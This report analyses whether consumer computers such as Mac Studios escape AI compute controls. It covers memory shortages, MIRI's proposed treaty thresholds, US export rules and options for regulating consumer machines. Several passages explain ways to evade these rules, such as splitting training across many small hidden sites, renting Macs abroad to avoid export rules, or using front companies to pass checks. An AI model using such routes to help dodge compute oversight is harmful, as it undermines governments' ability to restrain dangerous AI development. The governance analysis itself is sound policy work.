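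The new models did not end the shortage. In July Apple had warned that severe supply constraints would affect iPhone and Mac sales for months, and had compared memory prices to a "100-year flood" (Oreskovic, 2026, *Tim Cook signed off on his final Apple earnings call*). On 2 November its chief operating officer, Sabih Khan, said Macs would probably remain scarce through the holiday quarter (Snell, 2026, *He admit it!*). *Apple's Q4 2026 Results* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Tim Cook's successor, John Ternus, called the rise in memory costs "unprecedented" and that Apple expects further increases into 2027.

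Supply grew during the shortage, but far too slowly to change the estimates of total capacity. Mac revenue rose 28.7 percent in the June quarter and 23.7 percent in the September quarter from a year earlier, and Apple sold more Macs in fiscal 2026 than in any previous year. Part of the revenue growth came from higher prices, and Apple credited mostly two laptops, the MacBook Pro and the MacBook Neo. Apple does not report sales by model, so Mac Studio output may have grown much faster or hardly at all.

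### What AI companies do with their Macs

In late August 2026, many outlets reported that OpenAI had bought tens of thousands of Mac minis and Mac Studios within a few months, and that Anthropic was renting Mac minis through Amazon's cloud service. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Purchases Tens of Thousands of Mac minis, Mac Studios* (2026), Cult of Mac's *Blame AI companies for Mac mini and Mac Studio shortage* and iGeeksBlog all rely on a single article in the technology news site The Information, which cited unnamed people familiar with OpenAI's efforts. The story is plausible, but the number of outlets repeating it does not strengthen the evidence.

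How much the Macs add to inference capacity depends on whether the models run on them. According to TechRepublic, OpenAI uses the Macs for reinforcement learning and for training computer-use agents, which operate ordinary software by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. The model that decides what an agent does next can run on one machine while a second machine runs the apps and sends back what is on the screen. The second machine needs an operating system but no language model.

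Training an agent takes many of these second computers, because the agent learns from thousands of attempts and each attempt needs its own working desktop. Import AI (2025), a newsletter on AI research, describes OSGym, an academic system that runs more than a thousand copies of an operating system at once for this purpose. Developers also buy imitation websites for agents to practice on. OpenAI has bought hundreds, at about $20,000 each, according to SemiAnalysis. An agent learning to use Mac software needs macOS, which Apple licenses only for its own computers, with at most two virtual copies on each. A company that wants tens of thousands of macOS desktops therefore has to buy or rent many Macs.

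Most of OpenAI's Macs probably host agents whose models run on accelerators elsewhere. TechRepublic suggests that unified memory helps with work that moves back and forth between a model and the operating system. That would imply that the models run on the Macs, but the article gives no evidence that they do. OpenAI bought the machines before the M5 Ultra went on sale, when the fastest Mac was the M3 Ultra. Even 50,000 M3 Ultras would have matched only about 2,800 H100s on gpt-oss-120b, and OpenAI has so many accelerators that it would gain almost nothing from that.

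If so, the purchases added little or no inference capacity. They may even have reduced the capacity available to others, since each Mac that hosts an agent adds to the load on accelerators and leaves one fewer Mac for people who want to run models at home.

The same doubt applies to smaller buyers. Many of them use OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal AI agents. According to The Next Web, it works with both local models and hosted ones, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's. A Mac mini bought "for AI" may therefore only pass messages to a model in a data center. The scarcity of 64 GB and 96 GB machines suggests that some buyers do run models locally, because running only the agent takes much less memory. This is weak evidence, though, because a memory shortage would hit those versions hardest anyway.

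### What limits production

TSMC of Taiwan makes both Apple's Mac chips and Nvidia's accelerators, and it has a limited number of advanced production lines. According to Blake, Cook named processor manufacturing, not memory, as Apple's main bottleneck in the spring. That constraint has begun to ease. TSMC's newest process, 2 nanometer, now produces chips for the latest iPhones and the M6 Macs, and Khan said in November that this had taken pressure off the older lines.

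Memory has become the harder problem. Macs use a different kind from most accelerators, but the same few manufacturers make both and can shift factory capacity between them. Demand from AI data centers has raised the price of all memory. Apple has raised its prices and also expects a lower gross margin, forecasting 45 to 46 percent for the December quarter, down from 47.9 percent. Its purchase commitments grew by $33 billion in one quarter, which Snell attributes to the cost of memory.

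Packaging, the step that joins separate pieces of silicon into one product, is a known bottleneck for accelerators, whose processors sit beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory on a shared base. An Ultra chip also needs precise packaging, but in explaining the shortage publicly, Apple has mentioned processors and memory but not packaging.

Apple also has to decide which products get the scarce parts, and while memory is scarce, it has a good reason to put iPhones first. The iPhone brought in half of Apple's revenue in the September quarter. If a typical iPhone has 12 GB of memory and sells for $1,000, it brings in about $83 of revenue per gigabyte, compared with $57 for a 96 GB Mac Studio and $44 for a 512 GB one.

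Apple was not well prepared to supply businesses either. It had no engineering team for business customers, and it turned away companies that wanted to buy access to its own AI servers, according to MacRumors' *Apple Caught Off Guard by AI Demand* (2026). Some of those customers reportedly turned to Nvidia's DGX Spark.

### What a cap would free

A cap on holdings alone might leave factories making accelerators for whoever was still allowed to own them. A cap on production would free processor lines, memory and packaging all at once. A rough estimate of what Macs could make of that capacity starts from one B200 that nobody builds:

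1. A B200 contains about 1,600 square millimeters of processor silicon. Apple does not publish the size of the M5 Ultra, but if it is about half that, the silicon for one B200 makes two M5 Ultras.
2. Matching a B200 on gpt-oss-120b takes 29 to 42 M5 Ultras, so those two would do 5 to 7 percent of its work.
3. A B200 has 192 GB of high-bandwidth memory. Each gigabyte takes roughly three times as much factory capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so the same lines could make about 576 GB for Macs. That is enough for six machines with 96 GB but only one with 512 GB.

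Silicon supply therefore limits production of the cheapest M5 Ultra, while memory supply limits production of the largest. If manufacturers made only 512 GB machines, those machines would recover 2 to 3 percent of the lost work.

The earlier extrapolation puts 2026 accelerator sales at about 30 million H100-equivalents, or about 13 million B200s. A tenth of the silicon in those B200s would make 2.6 million M5 Ultras a year, about ten times the assumed annual sales of all Mac Studios, and these would cost buyers $14 billion. Running all day, they would equal 330,000 to 430,000 H100s, or about half a percent of the accelerators now in use. Even if all the silicon went into Macs, a year's output would equal 5 or 6 percent of the accelerators now in use.

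The estimate of Mac supply is probably too high for the first year or two. Accelerators and Mac chips often use different manufacturing processes, and a company cannot move a design from one to another without reworking it. New orders also take months to manufacture. On the other hand, memory prices should fall soon after data centers stop buying, which would make large-memory machines cheaper just as demand for them rose.

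### Whether makers would build consumer machines closer to accelerators

Those figures assume today's designs. A company that could no longer sell accelerators might build desktop computers with faster memory, more computing power and better interconnects, and sell those instead.

According to IAPS, chipmakers generally want consumer graphics cards to be poor at large AI workloads so that businesses buy the data-center versions, and Nvidia has deliberately limited the AI performance of some cards. IAPS adds that this incentive could reverse if consumer cards became the only way to earn money from the Chinese AI market. A worldwide cap would have a similar effect everywhere, because Nvidia would have little data-center business left to protect. Nvidia already sells an AI desktop, the DGX Spark, and could give a successor more memory and several times the bandwidth.

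Apple does not sell accelerators, so it has never had this reason to hold back. It added matrix-multiplication circuits to its graphics processors even without a cap on AI accelerators, and it could devote more of the chip to them.

A new chip usually takes two years or more to design and bring to market. Unless companies anticipated the cap, supply in its first years would come from existing designs. After that, new designs could narrow the gap with AI accelerators until the machines reached whatever limit the rule set.

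### The IAPS study of stockpiling

A government that lost access to accelerators might also try to collect consumer hardware in bulk. IAPS examined this possibility for China, where US export controls block most data-center chips but largely exempt gaming cards. Its report appears to date from 2024, because it describes GPT-5 as a future model and the fiscal 2025 US budget as a request.

IAPS simulated purchases through 2035 in three scenarios. In the baseline, Chinese buyers import cards legally and try not to provoke stricter rules. In the "massive investment" scenario, they spend heavily and still have broad market access. IAPS uses this scenario as an upper bound but considers it implausible, since imports on that scale would probably bring new restrictions. In the third, better enforcement reduces legal access and pushes some buying into illicit trade. IAPS also reviewed technical literature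 and interviewed experts in distributed computing to judge how well the cards would work together.

IAPS concluded that a well-funded effort could assemble hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards over ten years. Better policy and enforcement could cut that number by roughly two-thirds. The stockpile would be enough to reproduce GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, to train a model with the computing power IAPS expected GPT-5 to use. It would still fall short of the leading developers, and would amount to a fifth or less of the computing power that IAPS forecast from China's own AI chips. The decision to stockpile cards would depend largely on how available those chips were.

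Gaming cards were attractive mainly because of their price. IAPS found that high-end cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-center chips and delivered three to six times as much theoretical performance per dollar. A Mac with an M5 Ultra costs $5,499 and delivers up to 112 teraflops. That is about 20 billion operations a second per dollar, roughly half the 40 billion that an H100 provides at an assumed price of $25,000. A buyer who wanted computing power for training would therefore choose gaming cards or smuggled accelerators over Macs.

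Memory is the better reason to stockpile Macs. Since the study appeared, the leading open models have become too large for gaming cards, and a buyer can now download a capable model instead of training one. But the market for suitable Macs is small. If total Mac Studio sales are 250,000 a year, as assumed, someone who quietly bought a tenth of them for ten years would have 250,000 machines. Even if all were M5 Ultras, they would match only 31,000 to 42,000 H100s, a small fraction of the 660,000 H100-equivalents that smugglers probably brought into China through 2025.

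Buying faster would be harder to hide. OpenAI bought tens of thousands of Macs legally, so it had no need to hide them from a regulator, but the purchases were in the news within months.

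## Testing whether control thresholds cover these machines

MIRI's proposed agreement would, on its strictest reading, require the owner of three 512 GB Mac Studios in one building to register them as a cluster, but on its loosest reading it would not require registration for any number of Macs. US export rules are clearer, and their controls on AI chips don't cover any current Mac.

### What MIRI's agreement would count

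*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt the development of superhuman AI. The coalition would ban training runs above a set number of operations, for example 10²⁴, and would approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. To enforce these limits, it would find the world's AI chips and prohibit large concentrations of them outside monitored facilities.

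The agreement would still allow people to use existing AI. Inspectors would check whether the chips in a monitored facility were running existing models or training new ones. An owner of covered Macs could therefore keep running an open-weight model, but only under monitoring.

A "covered chip cluster" was originally defined as a group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, or 15,840 teraflops. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a hobbyist would be unlikely to exceed that threshold by accident.

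Chips count as one group if they meet any of three tests:

- They are in the same place.
- The connections between the machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total.
- Their owner has networked them to work together.

A single Thunderbolt 5 cable meets the second test, since Geerling put its real speed at 50 to 60 gigabits a second. But Macs may count as a cluster even without cables. The draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, defines clusters in the same way and gives as one example three servers with eight H100s each "residing in the same building". By that standard, a company could not avoid the limit by leaving the Macs in one office unconnected.

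### Why MIRI added a memory limit

In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* announced a second threshold, under which a cluster is also covered if it has more "accelerator memory" than 16 H100s (1,280 GB).

The reason was that a developer could evade the computing line by hiding thousands of chips at many small sites, each below 16 H100-equivalents, and training one model across all of them over the internet. The agreement already prohibited this, but an inspector who found one site might not be able to prove that it belonged to a larger network.

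Such a network works better if each site has a lot of memory, because each can then hold a larger model and the sites lose less efficiency to communication. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives the example of Nvidia's A100, which has up to 80 GB of memory, as much as an H100, but about a third of the arithmetic speed. Fifty A100s, with 4,000 GB in total, stay below the computing line, but the memory line allows only 16 of them.

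Rahman estimates that the memory threshold cuts the largest model that one hidden site could train from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. The developer would need about five times as many sites to train an equally good model, and a secret training run of 10²⁵ operations would cost roughly 50 percent more. In an announcement a month earlier, MIRI had estimated that the cost would nearly double for frontier-scale models.

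This reasoning is not about desktop computers, but the same imbalance is more extreme in Macs. A 512 GB M5 Ultra has about 15 times as much memory per teraflop as an A100.

### How many Macs cross each line

Checking the M5 Ultra against the computing threshold requires its arithmetic speed, which Apple does not publish. HMC Tech's chip database page *Apple 32-Core M5 Max vs Apple 40-Core M5 Max* lists 66 teraflops at 16 bits for the larger M5 Max. *Integer-Exact Microscaling* (2026), a paper on number formats for these chips, reports that an M5 Max sustained about 23 teraflops in a low-power mode that cut its speed to about a third, which implies about 69 at full speed. The M5 Ultra has twice as many graphics cores as the larger M5 Max, so it should reach about 133 teraflops, somewhat above the estimate of 112 used earlier for throughput.

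The table shows how many units it takes to exceed each line, assuming that both lines apply to every machine listed.

| Machine or chip | Memory | Teraflops at 16 bits | Units to pass the memory line | Units to pass the computing line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 512 GB | about 133 | 3 | about 120 |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 256 GB | about 133 | 6 | about 120 |
| Mac Studio, M3 Ultra | 512 GB | about 26 | 3 | about 610 |
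| Nvidia DGX Spark | 128 GB | about 125 | 11 | about 127 |
| AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 395 desktop | 128 GB | about 59 | 11 | about 270 |
| Nvidia A100 | 80 GB | 312 | 17 | 51 |
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 990 | 17 | 17 |

Two 512 GB Mac Studios hold 1,024 GB, which is below the memory threshold, but three hold 1,536 GB and exceed it. The three cost about $67,000 and together provide about 400 teraflops, or 2.5 percent of the computing threshold.

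Three Macs also pose very little threat as training hardware. At 40 percent of their peak speed, they would take about two years to perform 10²² operations, the level at which monitoring begins, and about 200 years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴. Sixteen H100s at the same efficiency would reach the banned level in about five years.

The memory threshold affects inference more. At 4.5 bits per parameter, 1,280 GB holds at most about 2.3 trillion parameters. The two largest models in the earlier comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen3.8 2.4T, would not fit on any unregistered cluster of Macs or H100s at that precision. Two 512 GB Macs could still run any of the other nine.

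The treaty draft notes that the 16-H100 limit is twice the level the book describes as clearly safe, and it provides for changing the limit over time. If the coalition lowered both thresholds to eight H100s, the memory threshold would be 640 GB, and two 512 GB Macs would exceed it.

### Whether a Mac contains an AI chip

The treaty draft defines AI chips as "specialized integrated circuits designed primarily for AI computations". An M5 Ultra does not fit that description well, because it is the main processor of a general-purpose computer and its owner may use it only to edit video.

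The rest of the definition suggests that the M5 Ultra would be covered. It lists graphics processors and neural processors as examples, and the M5 Ultra contains both. It also includes hardware that was not designed for AI but "can be effectively repurposed". It would be hard to argue that the M5 Ultra is unsuitable, since Apple markets it to AI researchers and suggests that "enterprise teams can cluster multiple systems". A bracketed note leaves a more precise definition to an annex that has not been written.

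If the annex excluded Macs, neither threshold would apply to them, no matter how many there were. This is slightly uncertain, because the definition of a networked cluster refers to "chips", not "AI chips". A strict reader could argue that the definition includes ordinary processors, although MIRI clearly wrote the agreement with specialized hardware in mind.

If the annex included every Apple chip with a capable graphics processor, the memory threshold would cover much more than the Mac Studio. Twenty-one MacBook Pros with 64 GB each hold 1,344 GB. So do 84 basic laptops with 16 GB each, so an ordinary school could need to register. MIRI is unlikely to have intended this result, because it wanted limits loose enough that ordinary individuals would never break them by accident.

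### Whether unified memory is accelerator memory

Even if an M5 Ultra is an AI chip, its memory might not count. On a conventional server, accelerator memory is easy to tell apart from main memory, but a Mac uses one pool for both. The graphics processor can use most of that pool, which is a reason to count it, but the pool is also main memory, which MIRI did not set out to limit.

MIRI's announcement adds to the uncertainty. Its revised definition refers to accelerator memory, but the sentence introducing that definition refers to "high-bandwidth memory", a specific type that Macs do not use. But Apple describes its own memory as "high-bandwidth unified memory", so the phrase alone would not settle a dispute over whether Macs are covered.

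US export law has a more precise test for high-bandwidth memory, and a Mac's memory almost certainly falls below it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, published it in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). To count as high-bandwidth, memory must deliver more than 2 GB a second per square millimeter of its package. An M5 Ultra would meet that definition only if its memory packages covered less than 600 square millimeters in total. Apple does not publish their size, but eight packages of 150 square millimeters each, a plausible arrangement, would deliver 1 GB a second per square millimeter. The H100's memory delivers roughly 6 GB.

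Later texts have not resolved the question:

- Rahman's paper, from May 2026, describes the limit as 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory. It distinguishes this from GDDR, the type on most graphics cards, in explaining why rendering farms would fall below the threshold.
- The treaty draft on If Anyone Builds It still had only the computing line in June 2026.
- *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026), a November paper on finding hidden data centers, interprets the limit as 1,280 GB of accelerator memory with "no restriction on CPU RAM". On a Mac, the same memory fits both halves of that description.

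Rahman's wording is the best evidence of what MIRI meant, because the paper sets out the research behind the revision. That wording supports reading the memory threshold as excluding Macs. The table shows how much the two definitions affect which machines are covered.

| Is an M5 Ultra an AI chip? | Does unified memory count? | M5 Ultras with 512 GB that an owner could keep unregistered |
|---|---|---|
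| No | No effect | any number |
| Yes | No | about 119 |
| Yes | Yes | 2 |

In the middle case, 119 unregistered M5 Ultras could do as much work on gpt-oss-120b as 15 to 20 H100s, if six to eight M5 Ultras equal one H100. That is about as many accelerators as the computing line allows. The machines could also form 29 groups of four, each running its own copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model too large for 16 H100s to hold.

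A limit on high-bandwidth memory alone would also miss powerful graphics cards. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 has 96 GB of GDDR memory and about half the arithmetic speed of an H100. Thirty-one of them would stay below the computing limit and hold almost 3,000 GB, more than twice the memory limit. These cards are much better suited to training than Macs are, so limiting only high-bandwidth memory would leave open part of the gap MIRI wanted to close.

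Counting unified memory would also make tracking harder and more intrusive, because many more places would exceed the threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, regards a memory maximum as one possible answer to distributed training. It warns that lowering the permitted size of unmonitored clusters would cause similar problems.

### How US export rules measure a chip

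The US controls depend on a chip's speed, size and purpose. They restrict who may receive it, not how many chips someone may own. Their main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

Multiplying by the number of bits makes speeds at different precisions comparable. BIS uses whichever precision gives the highest result, ignores speedups from skipping zeros, and adds up the performance of all the processing units on the chip. An H100 performs 990 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or 15,840.

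A second measure, performance density, divides TPP by the chip's area in square millimeters. It prevents a company from avoiding the main threshold by selling several small, efficient chips instead of one large one.

For chips designed or marketed for data centers, BIS applies these thresholds:

| Level of control | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 4,800 or more | any |
| Stricter | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
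| Lighter | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Lighter | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

Other chips are controlled only above the 4,800 line, and even then the exporter may be able to use a license exception. To explain why the rules rely on a product's purpose, IAPS said it knew of no technical definition precise enough to stop chip designers from working around it.

### Where the M5 Ultra falls

The M5 Ultra's graphics processor performs about 133 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, which gives a TPP of about 2,120. Using 8-bit numbers hardly changes the TPP. *Integer-Exact Microscaling* found that 8-bit integers ran 1.91 to 1.97 times as fast as 16-bit numbers on the M5 Max, and each 8-bit operation counts half as much toward TPP. The chip gains no speed from 4-bit floating-point numbers, so they give a much lower TPP.

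The M5 Ultra also has a 32-core Neural Engine, a separate AI processor, and the rules require counting its performance too. Apple rated the 16-core version in its M4 chip at 38 trillion operations a second. If that figure is for 8-bit numbers and the 32-core version is twice as fast, the Neural Engine adds about 610, for a total of about 2,730. The central processor's matrix circuits would add a little more.

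These figures are estimates. Even the highest earlier estimate of the chip's speed, 204 teraflops, would give a total of about 3,870 with the Neural Engine included, which is still below 4,800.

| Chip | Estimated TPP | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| M3 Ultra | about 420 | below every threshold |
| AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | about 940 | below every threshold |
| M5 Max | about 1,060 | below every threshold |
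| Nvidia DGX Spark | about 2,000 | not controlled if sold as a desktop |
| M5 Ultra | about 2,120, or 2,730 with the Neural Engine | not controlled if sold as a desktop |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | about 6,700 | controlled, with a possible license exception |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,840 | controlled |

The exemption could matter if Apple sold the same chip in a server. If the chip has an area of about 800 square millimeters, as assumed earlier, its performance density is about 2.7, or 3.4 with the Neural Engine. A data-center version would fall just below the threshold for the lighter controls if only the graphics processor were counted, but would meet it if the Neural Engine were included.

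Counting the Neural Engine also lowers the number of M5 Ultras needed to cross MIRI's computing threshold, because MIRI adds up the TPP of all the chips. At 2,730 TPP each, the number falls from about 120 to 93.

These thresholds don't depend on memory capacity, so a 96 GB Mac Studio and a 512 GB one with the same processor receive the same treatment, although only the second can hold the stronger open models. US rules do use memory bandwidth in deciding some license applications. Under a policy announced in January 2026, officials consider certain exports to China case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB a second, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The M5 Ultra needs no such license, and its bandwidth of 1,200 GB a second is far below that limit.

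### The rule that took effect in November 2026

The newest US rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It is meant to stop companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo from renting the computing power they cannot import. An exporter needs a license if it knows controlled chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides such companies with a significant amount of computing.

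Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, puts the threshold at a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. Data centers that share work as a single system count together. The rule also extends the license requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for companies headquartered in the United States. It formally ends most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and BIS never enforced.

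None of the changes that Morrison Foerster lists would bring Macs under export controls. About 4,400 to 5,700 M5 Ultras would together reach a TPP of 12 million, but the rule counts only chips and computers that BIS already classifies as controlled, so a Chinese company could rent thousands of Mac Studios in Singapore without triggering it. Putting the Macs in a data center would not change this, because the exemption depends on how the maker designed and marketed the chip. Other export rules, such as country embargoes and sanctions on particular buyers, would still apply.

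The rule does affect companies that manufacture and package chips, which must presume that an advanced processor is a controlled data-center chip unless they can show otherwise, for example with a datasheet from a BIS-approved designer. They can also show that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, but Apple's Ultra chips have had more than 100 billion since 2022. The presumption applies only to manufacturers and packagers, so a store selling a Mac Studio can ignore it. BIS now allows fewer ways to overcome the presumption for some designers' chips, depending on where the designer is based.

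### A threshold that consumer computers overtook

A successor to the M5 Ultra could cross the 4,800 threshold. It would need to be only 1.8 to 2.3 times as fast as the M5 Ultra, and Apple claims that the M5 Ultra improved on the M3 Ultra by up to 4.3 times. If the successor crossed the threshold, exporters would need a license exception to send an ordinary desktop computer to some countries.

Something similar happened in 1999. US rules then rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and exporters had to notify the government before sending a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to certain countries, including China and Russia. That August, the Bureau of Export Administration (1999), now called BIS, announced that the threshold would rise to 6,500 MTOPS. But the change could not take effect until about 180 days after the president sent a report to Congress on 26 July.

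Apple released the Power Mac G4 during the wait, on 31 August. The 450 MHz version was rated at 2,775 MTOPS, according to the technology site TechJunkie, so it was above the old limit and well below the new one. Apple used the restriction in a television commercial that showed tanks surrounding the computer. Freethink's *When the Mac was a “munition”* quotes a claim from the time that Apple was "prohibited from exporting it to over 50 nations". That was an exaggeration, because exporters could still send such computers to many of the affected countries with government approval, according to TechJunkie. The higher threshold took effect in January 2000.

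Intel's consumer products, like Apple's, had caught up with the limit. The Pentium III, a common PC processor, rated between about 930 and 2,630 MTOPS, according to the Arms Control Association's *Clinton Revises Computer Export Control Regulations*. The government kept raising its thresholds, and in February 2000 a White House spokesman said officials wanted their decisions to "move as quickly as the market", the Arms Control Association reported. For military buyers in the country group that included China and Russia, the export licensing threshold rose from 2,000 MTOPS in July 1999 to 85,000 in February 2001.

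## Choosing whether to exempt, limit or redesign consumer machines

Governments that cap AI accelerators could exempt consumer computers but require sellers to report bulk purchases. The reporting rule would barely burden ordinary users and would probably reveal anyone who collected thousands of machines. It would not stop one person from running a capable model at home. Only limits on individual machines or controls on models could do that, and neither would affect the machines and models people already have.

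The table compares seven options, which governments could combine.

| Option | What it would cover | Cost to ordinary users | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | nothing | none | data centers full of consumer machines |
| Memory or bandwidth line | large-memory desktops | registration for some video editors, researchers and small firms | new products just below the line, or strong models that fit below it |
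| Limit on fast links | machines working as one computer | slower external drives, if the limit applies to the whole port | software that splits models over ordinary networks |
| Reporting of bulk purchases | organizations that collect machines | paperwork for large buyers | many small orders that end up in one place |
| Production cap with tradable permits | growth in the total number of machines | higher prices | rising permit prices while AI firms buy most of the machines |
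| Redesigned chips | training, and perhaps some inference, on new machines | less control over their own computers | working bypasses, or high prices for older machines |
| Controls on open-weight models | new models on any machine | no new models to run privately | new models from leaks or from countries outside the agreement |

### The case for exemption

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that hardware is a good point of control for AI because large projects are easy to detect, governments can keep physical chips from people, computing power is easy to measure, and a few companies dominate production. The first two advantages mostly don't apply to consumer computers.

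Sastry and colleagues also warn that hardware controls can threaten privacy and concentrate power. They first propose excluding small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing from these controls. They accept that some small-scale uses, such as specialized military AI, could still pose major risks, but think these probably need other remedies.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a report on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", apply similar reasoning to consumer chips. The guarantees would come from a security processor attached to each AI chip, which could prove how the owner was using the chip or block forbidden uses. Aarne and Petrie think governments could probably exempt consumer chips, for three reasons:

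- Intelligence agencies and data-center inspectors would soon notice a state or large company using consumer chips on a large scale.
- There are probably too few consumer chips for a very large stockpile, and a buyer who took a big share of them would stand out.
- If small-scale misuse did become a serious threat, restricting new sales would not help much, because governments could not practically recall the chips people already own.

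The proposed exemption would still require governments to make reasonable efforts to limit how useful consumer chips are for large-scale computing and to stop anyone from stockpiling them.

The news coverage of OpenAI's Mac purchases fits the first reason. The third reason is weaker for large-memory machines. By the earlier estimate, only about 140,000 computers with 256 GB or more are in use, so early limits on sales could still prevent most future growth in their number.

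Aarne and Petrie concede that malicious people could use consumer chips for inference and fine-tuning (training an existing model further). They expect such people to lack access to powerful models, because the security processors would help keep those models' parameters secret. But the parameters of open-weight models are already public, and one 512 GB Mac Studio can run GLM-5.3, the open model behind the Firefox attacks described earlier. The case for exempting consumer machines is therefore strong if the aim is to prevent large secret projects, but much weaker if the aim is to prevent misuse by individuals.

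They also argue that better algorithms help organizations with the most hardware at least as much as everyone else, so defenders will probably still have the stronger models. That may be true, but a stronger model doesn't protect people until they install the fixes it produces, and the Firefox attacks exploited the delay before installation.

### Keeping the data-center distinction for now

If consumer machines are exempt, officials need a way to tell consumer chips from data-center chips. Under US export rules, this depends on whether the maker designed or marketed the chip for data centers. IAPS advised the US government to keep this test for now while looking for a technical definition to replace it.

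IAPS also recommended that officials track where consumer graphics cards go and whether buyers use them for large AI workloads. Officials would refuse license exceptions to organizations on US restricted lists, and for any future card highly suitable for such workloads. Manufacturers would void warranties and refuse support for cards they suspected were in data centers in countries of concern.

The advice was about gaming cards going to China, and some of it doesn't apply well to Macs. Companies keep Macs in data centers for ordinary reasons, such as testing iPhone apps, so a warranty rule would affect many businesses that have nothing to do with AI models. Marketing is also a weak test because Apple advertises Macs to both video editors and AI researchers.

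The idea of withdrawing the exemption from unusually suitable products transfers better. Officials could review consumer machines every year by measuring how much batched work each one can do. If a desktop came close to matching an H100, which now does the work of six to eight M5 Ultras, there would be little reason to treat the two differently.

### Lines on memory, bandwidth and links

A threshold based on bandwidth alone that was low enough to cover a Mac Studio with the M5 Ultra, at 1,200 GB a second, would also cover the RTX 5090, a gaming card with 1,792 GB a second. A threshold based on memory capacity alone would cover ordinary servers.

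A rule based on both memory capacity and bandwidth would be more precise than one based on either alone. For example, it could cover any machine whose graphics processor can read more than 256 GB of memory at over 500 GB a second. That would include the 512 GB Mac Studio but no gaming card.

Judging by the earlier comparison of open models, however, banning the largest Mac would barely reduce what one machine can do. The best model that fits on a single 512 GB Mac scored 327, while Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which can fit on a 128 GB Mac, scored 320. The best open model of any size scored 341.

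Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "pause button" for large training runs. They prefer to base its trigger on the number of operations a training run uses and the number a cluster can perform each second. They think memory speed and link speed could help in follow-up investigations but are too complex and variable for a clear rule.

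A limit on links would mainly target training. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes fast communication between accelerators as a key requirement for training the most advanced models, and therefore as an important point for enforcement.

Inference depends on links much less. Four M5 Ultras could run Kimi K3.1 Pro over an ordinary network if the software divided the model by layers:

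1. The model reads about 59 GB of parameters per token, so the ceiling is 1,200 ÷ 59, or about 20 tokens a second.
2. At half the ceiling, the group would write about 10 tokens a second for one user, compared with an estimated 16 to 29 when RDMA links the machines.

A limit on links between machines would slow a model split across several of them, but the owner could still use it. With several requests in progress, each machine could work on a different one, so total output would fall less than the speed of a single request. The limit would not affect a model that fits on one machine.

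Such a limit need not affect ordinary users much. Apple could remove RDMA from future versions of macOS and screens and drives would still work normally, although owners could keep the old version. Slowing the Thunderbolt port itself would hurt people who edit video from external drives. Aarne and Petrie suggest a small tax on fast networking as a milder way to discourage its use in consumer chips.

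### Reporting bulk purchases

Aarne and Petrie also suggest asking distributors to document that a random sample of their consumer chips went to ordinary buyers. Elsewhere they give a formula for finding tampered chips by random inspection, and it works for diverted computers too:

chance of checking at least one diverted machine = 1 − (1 − share of sales checked)^(number of machines diverted)

Suppose officials check one Mac Studio sale in every thousand. If Apple sells 250,000 a year, as assumed earlier, that is only 250 checks.

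| Machines one buyer secretly collects | Chance that officials check at least one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

The checks would miss most small projects, but a hundred M5 Ultras do only as much batched work as 12 to 17 H100s. A bigger weakness is that a front company with convincing paperwork could pass a check, and distributors' records would not include second-hand sales.

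A reporting rule could supplement the checks. Anyone who bought more than, say, 100 large-memory machines in a year would have to report where the machines were and what they were used for. The 1,000-person company in the earlier example would not have to report, because it needed only 45 to 66 M5 Ultras. Schools that buy laptops by the hundred would also be spared, because the rule would cover only large-memory machines.

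### How Plan A treats consumer hardware

The AI Futures Project published Plan A in July 2026. Its chip rules apply mainly to specialized AI chips. Factories, buyers and data centers would have to register and accept inspections.

Scott Alexander explains the plan's treatment of consumer machines in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He is sympathetic to the project and helped write its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*.

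Alexander says Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, linked together. He thinks the Chinese government could just conceivably enlist that many devices, but not in secret. The plan therefore leaves consumer hardware alone at first.

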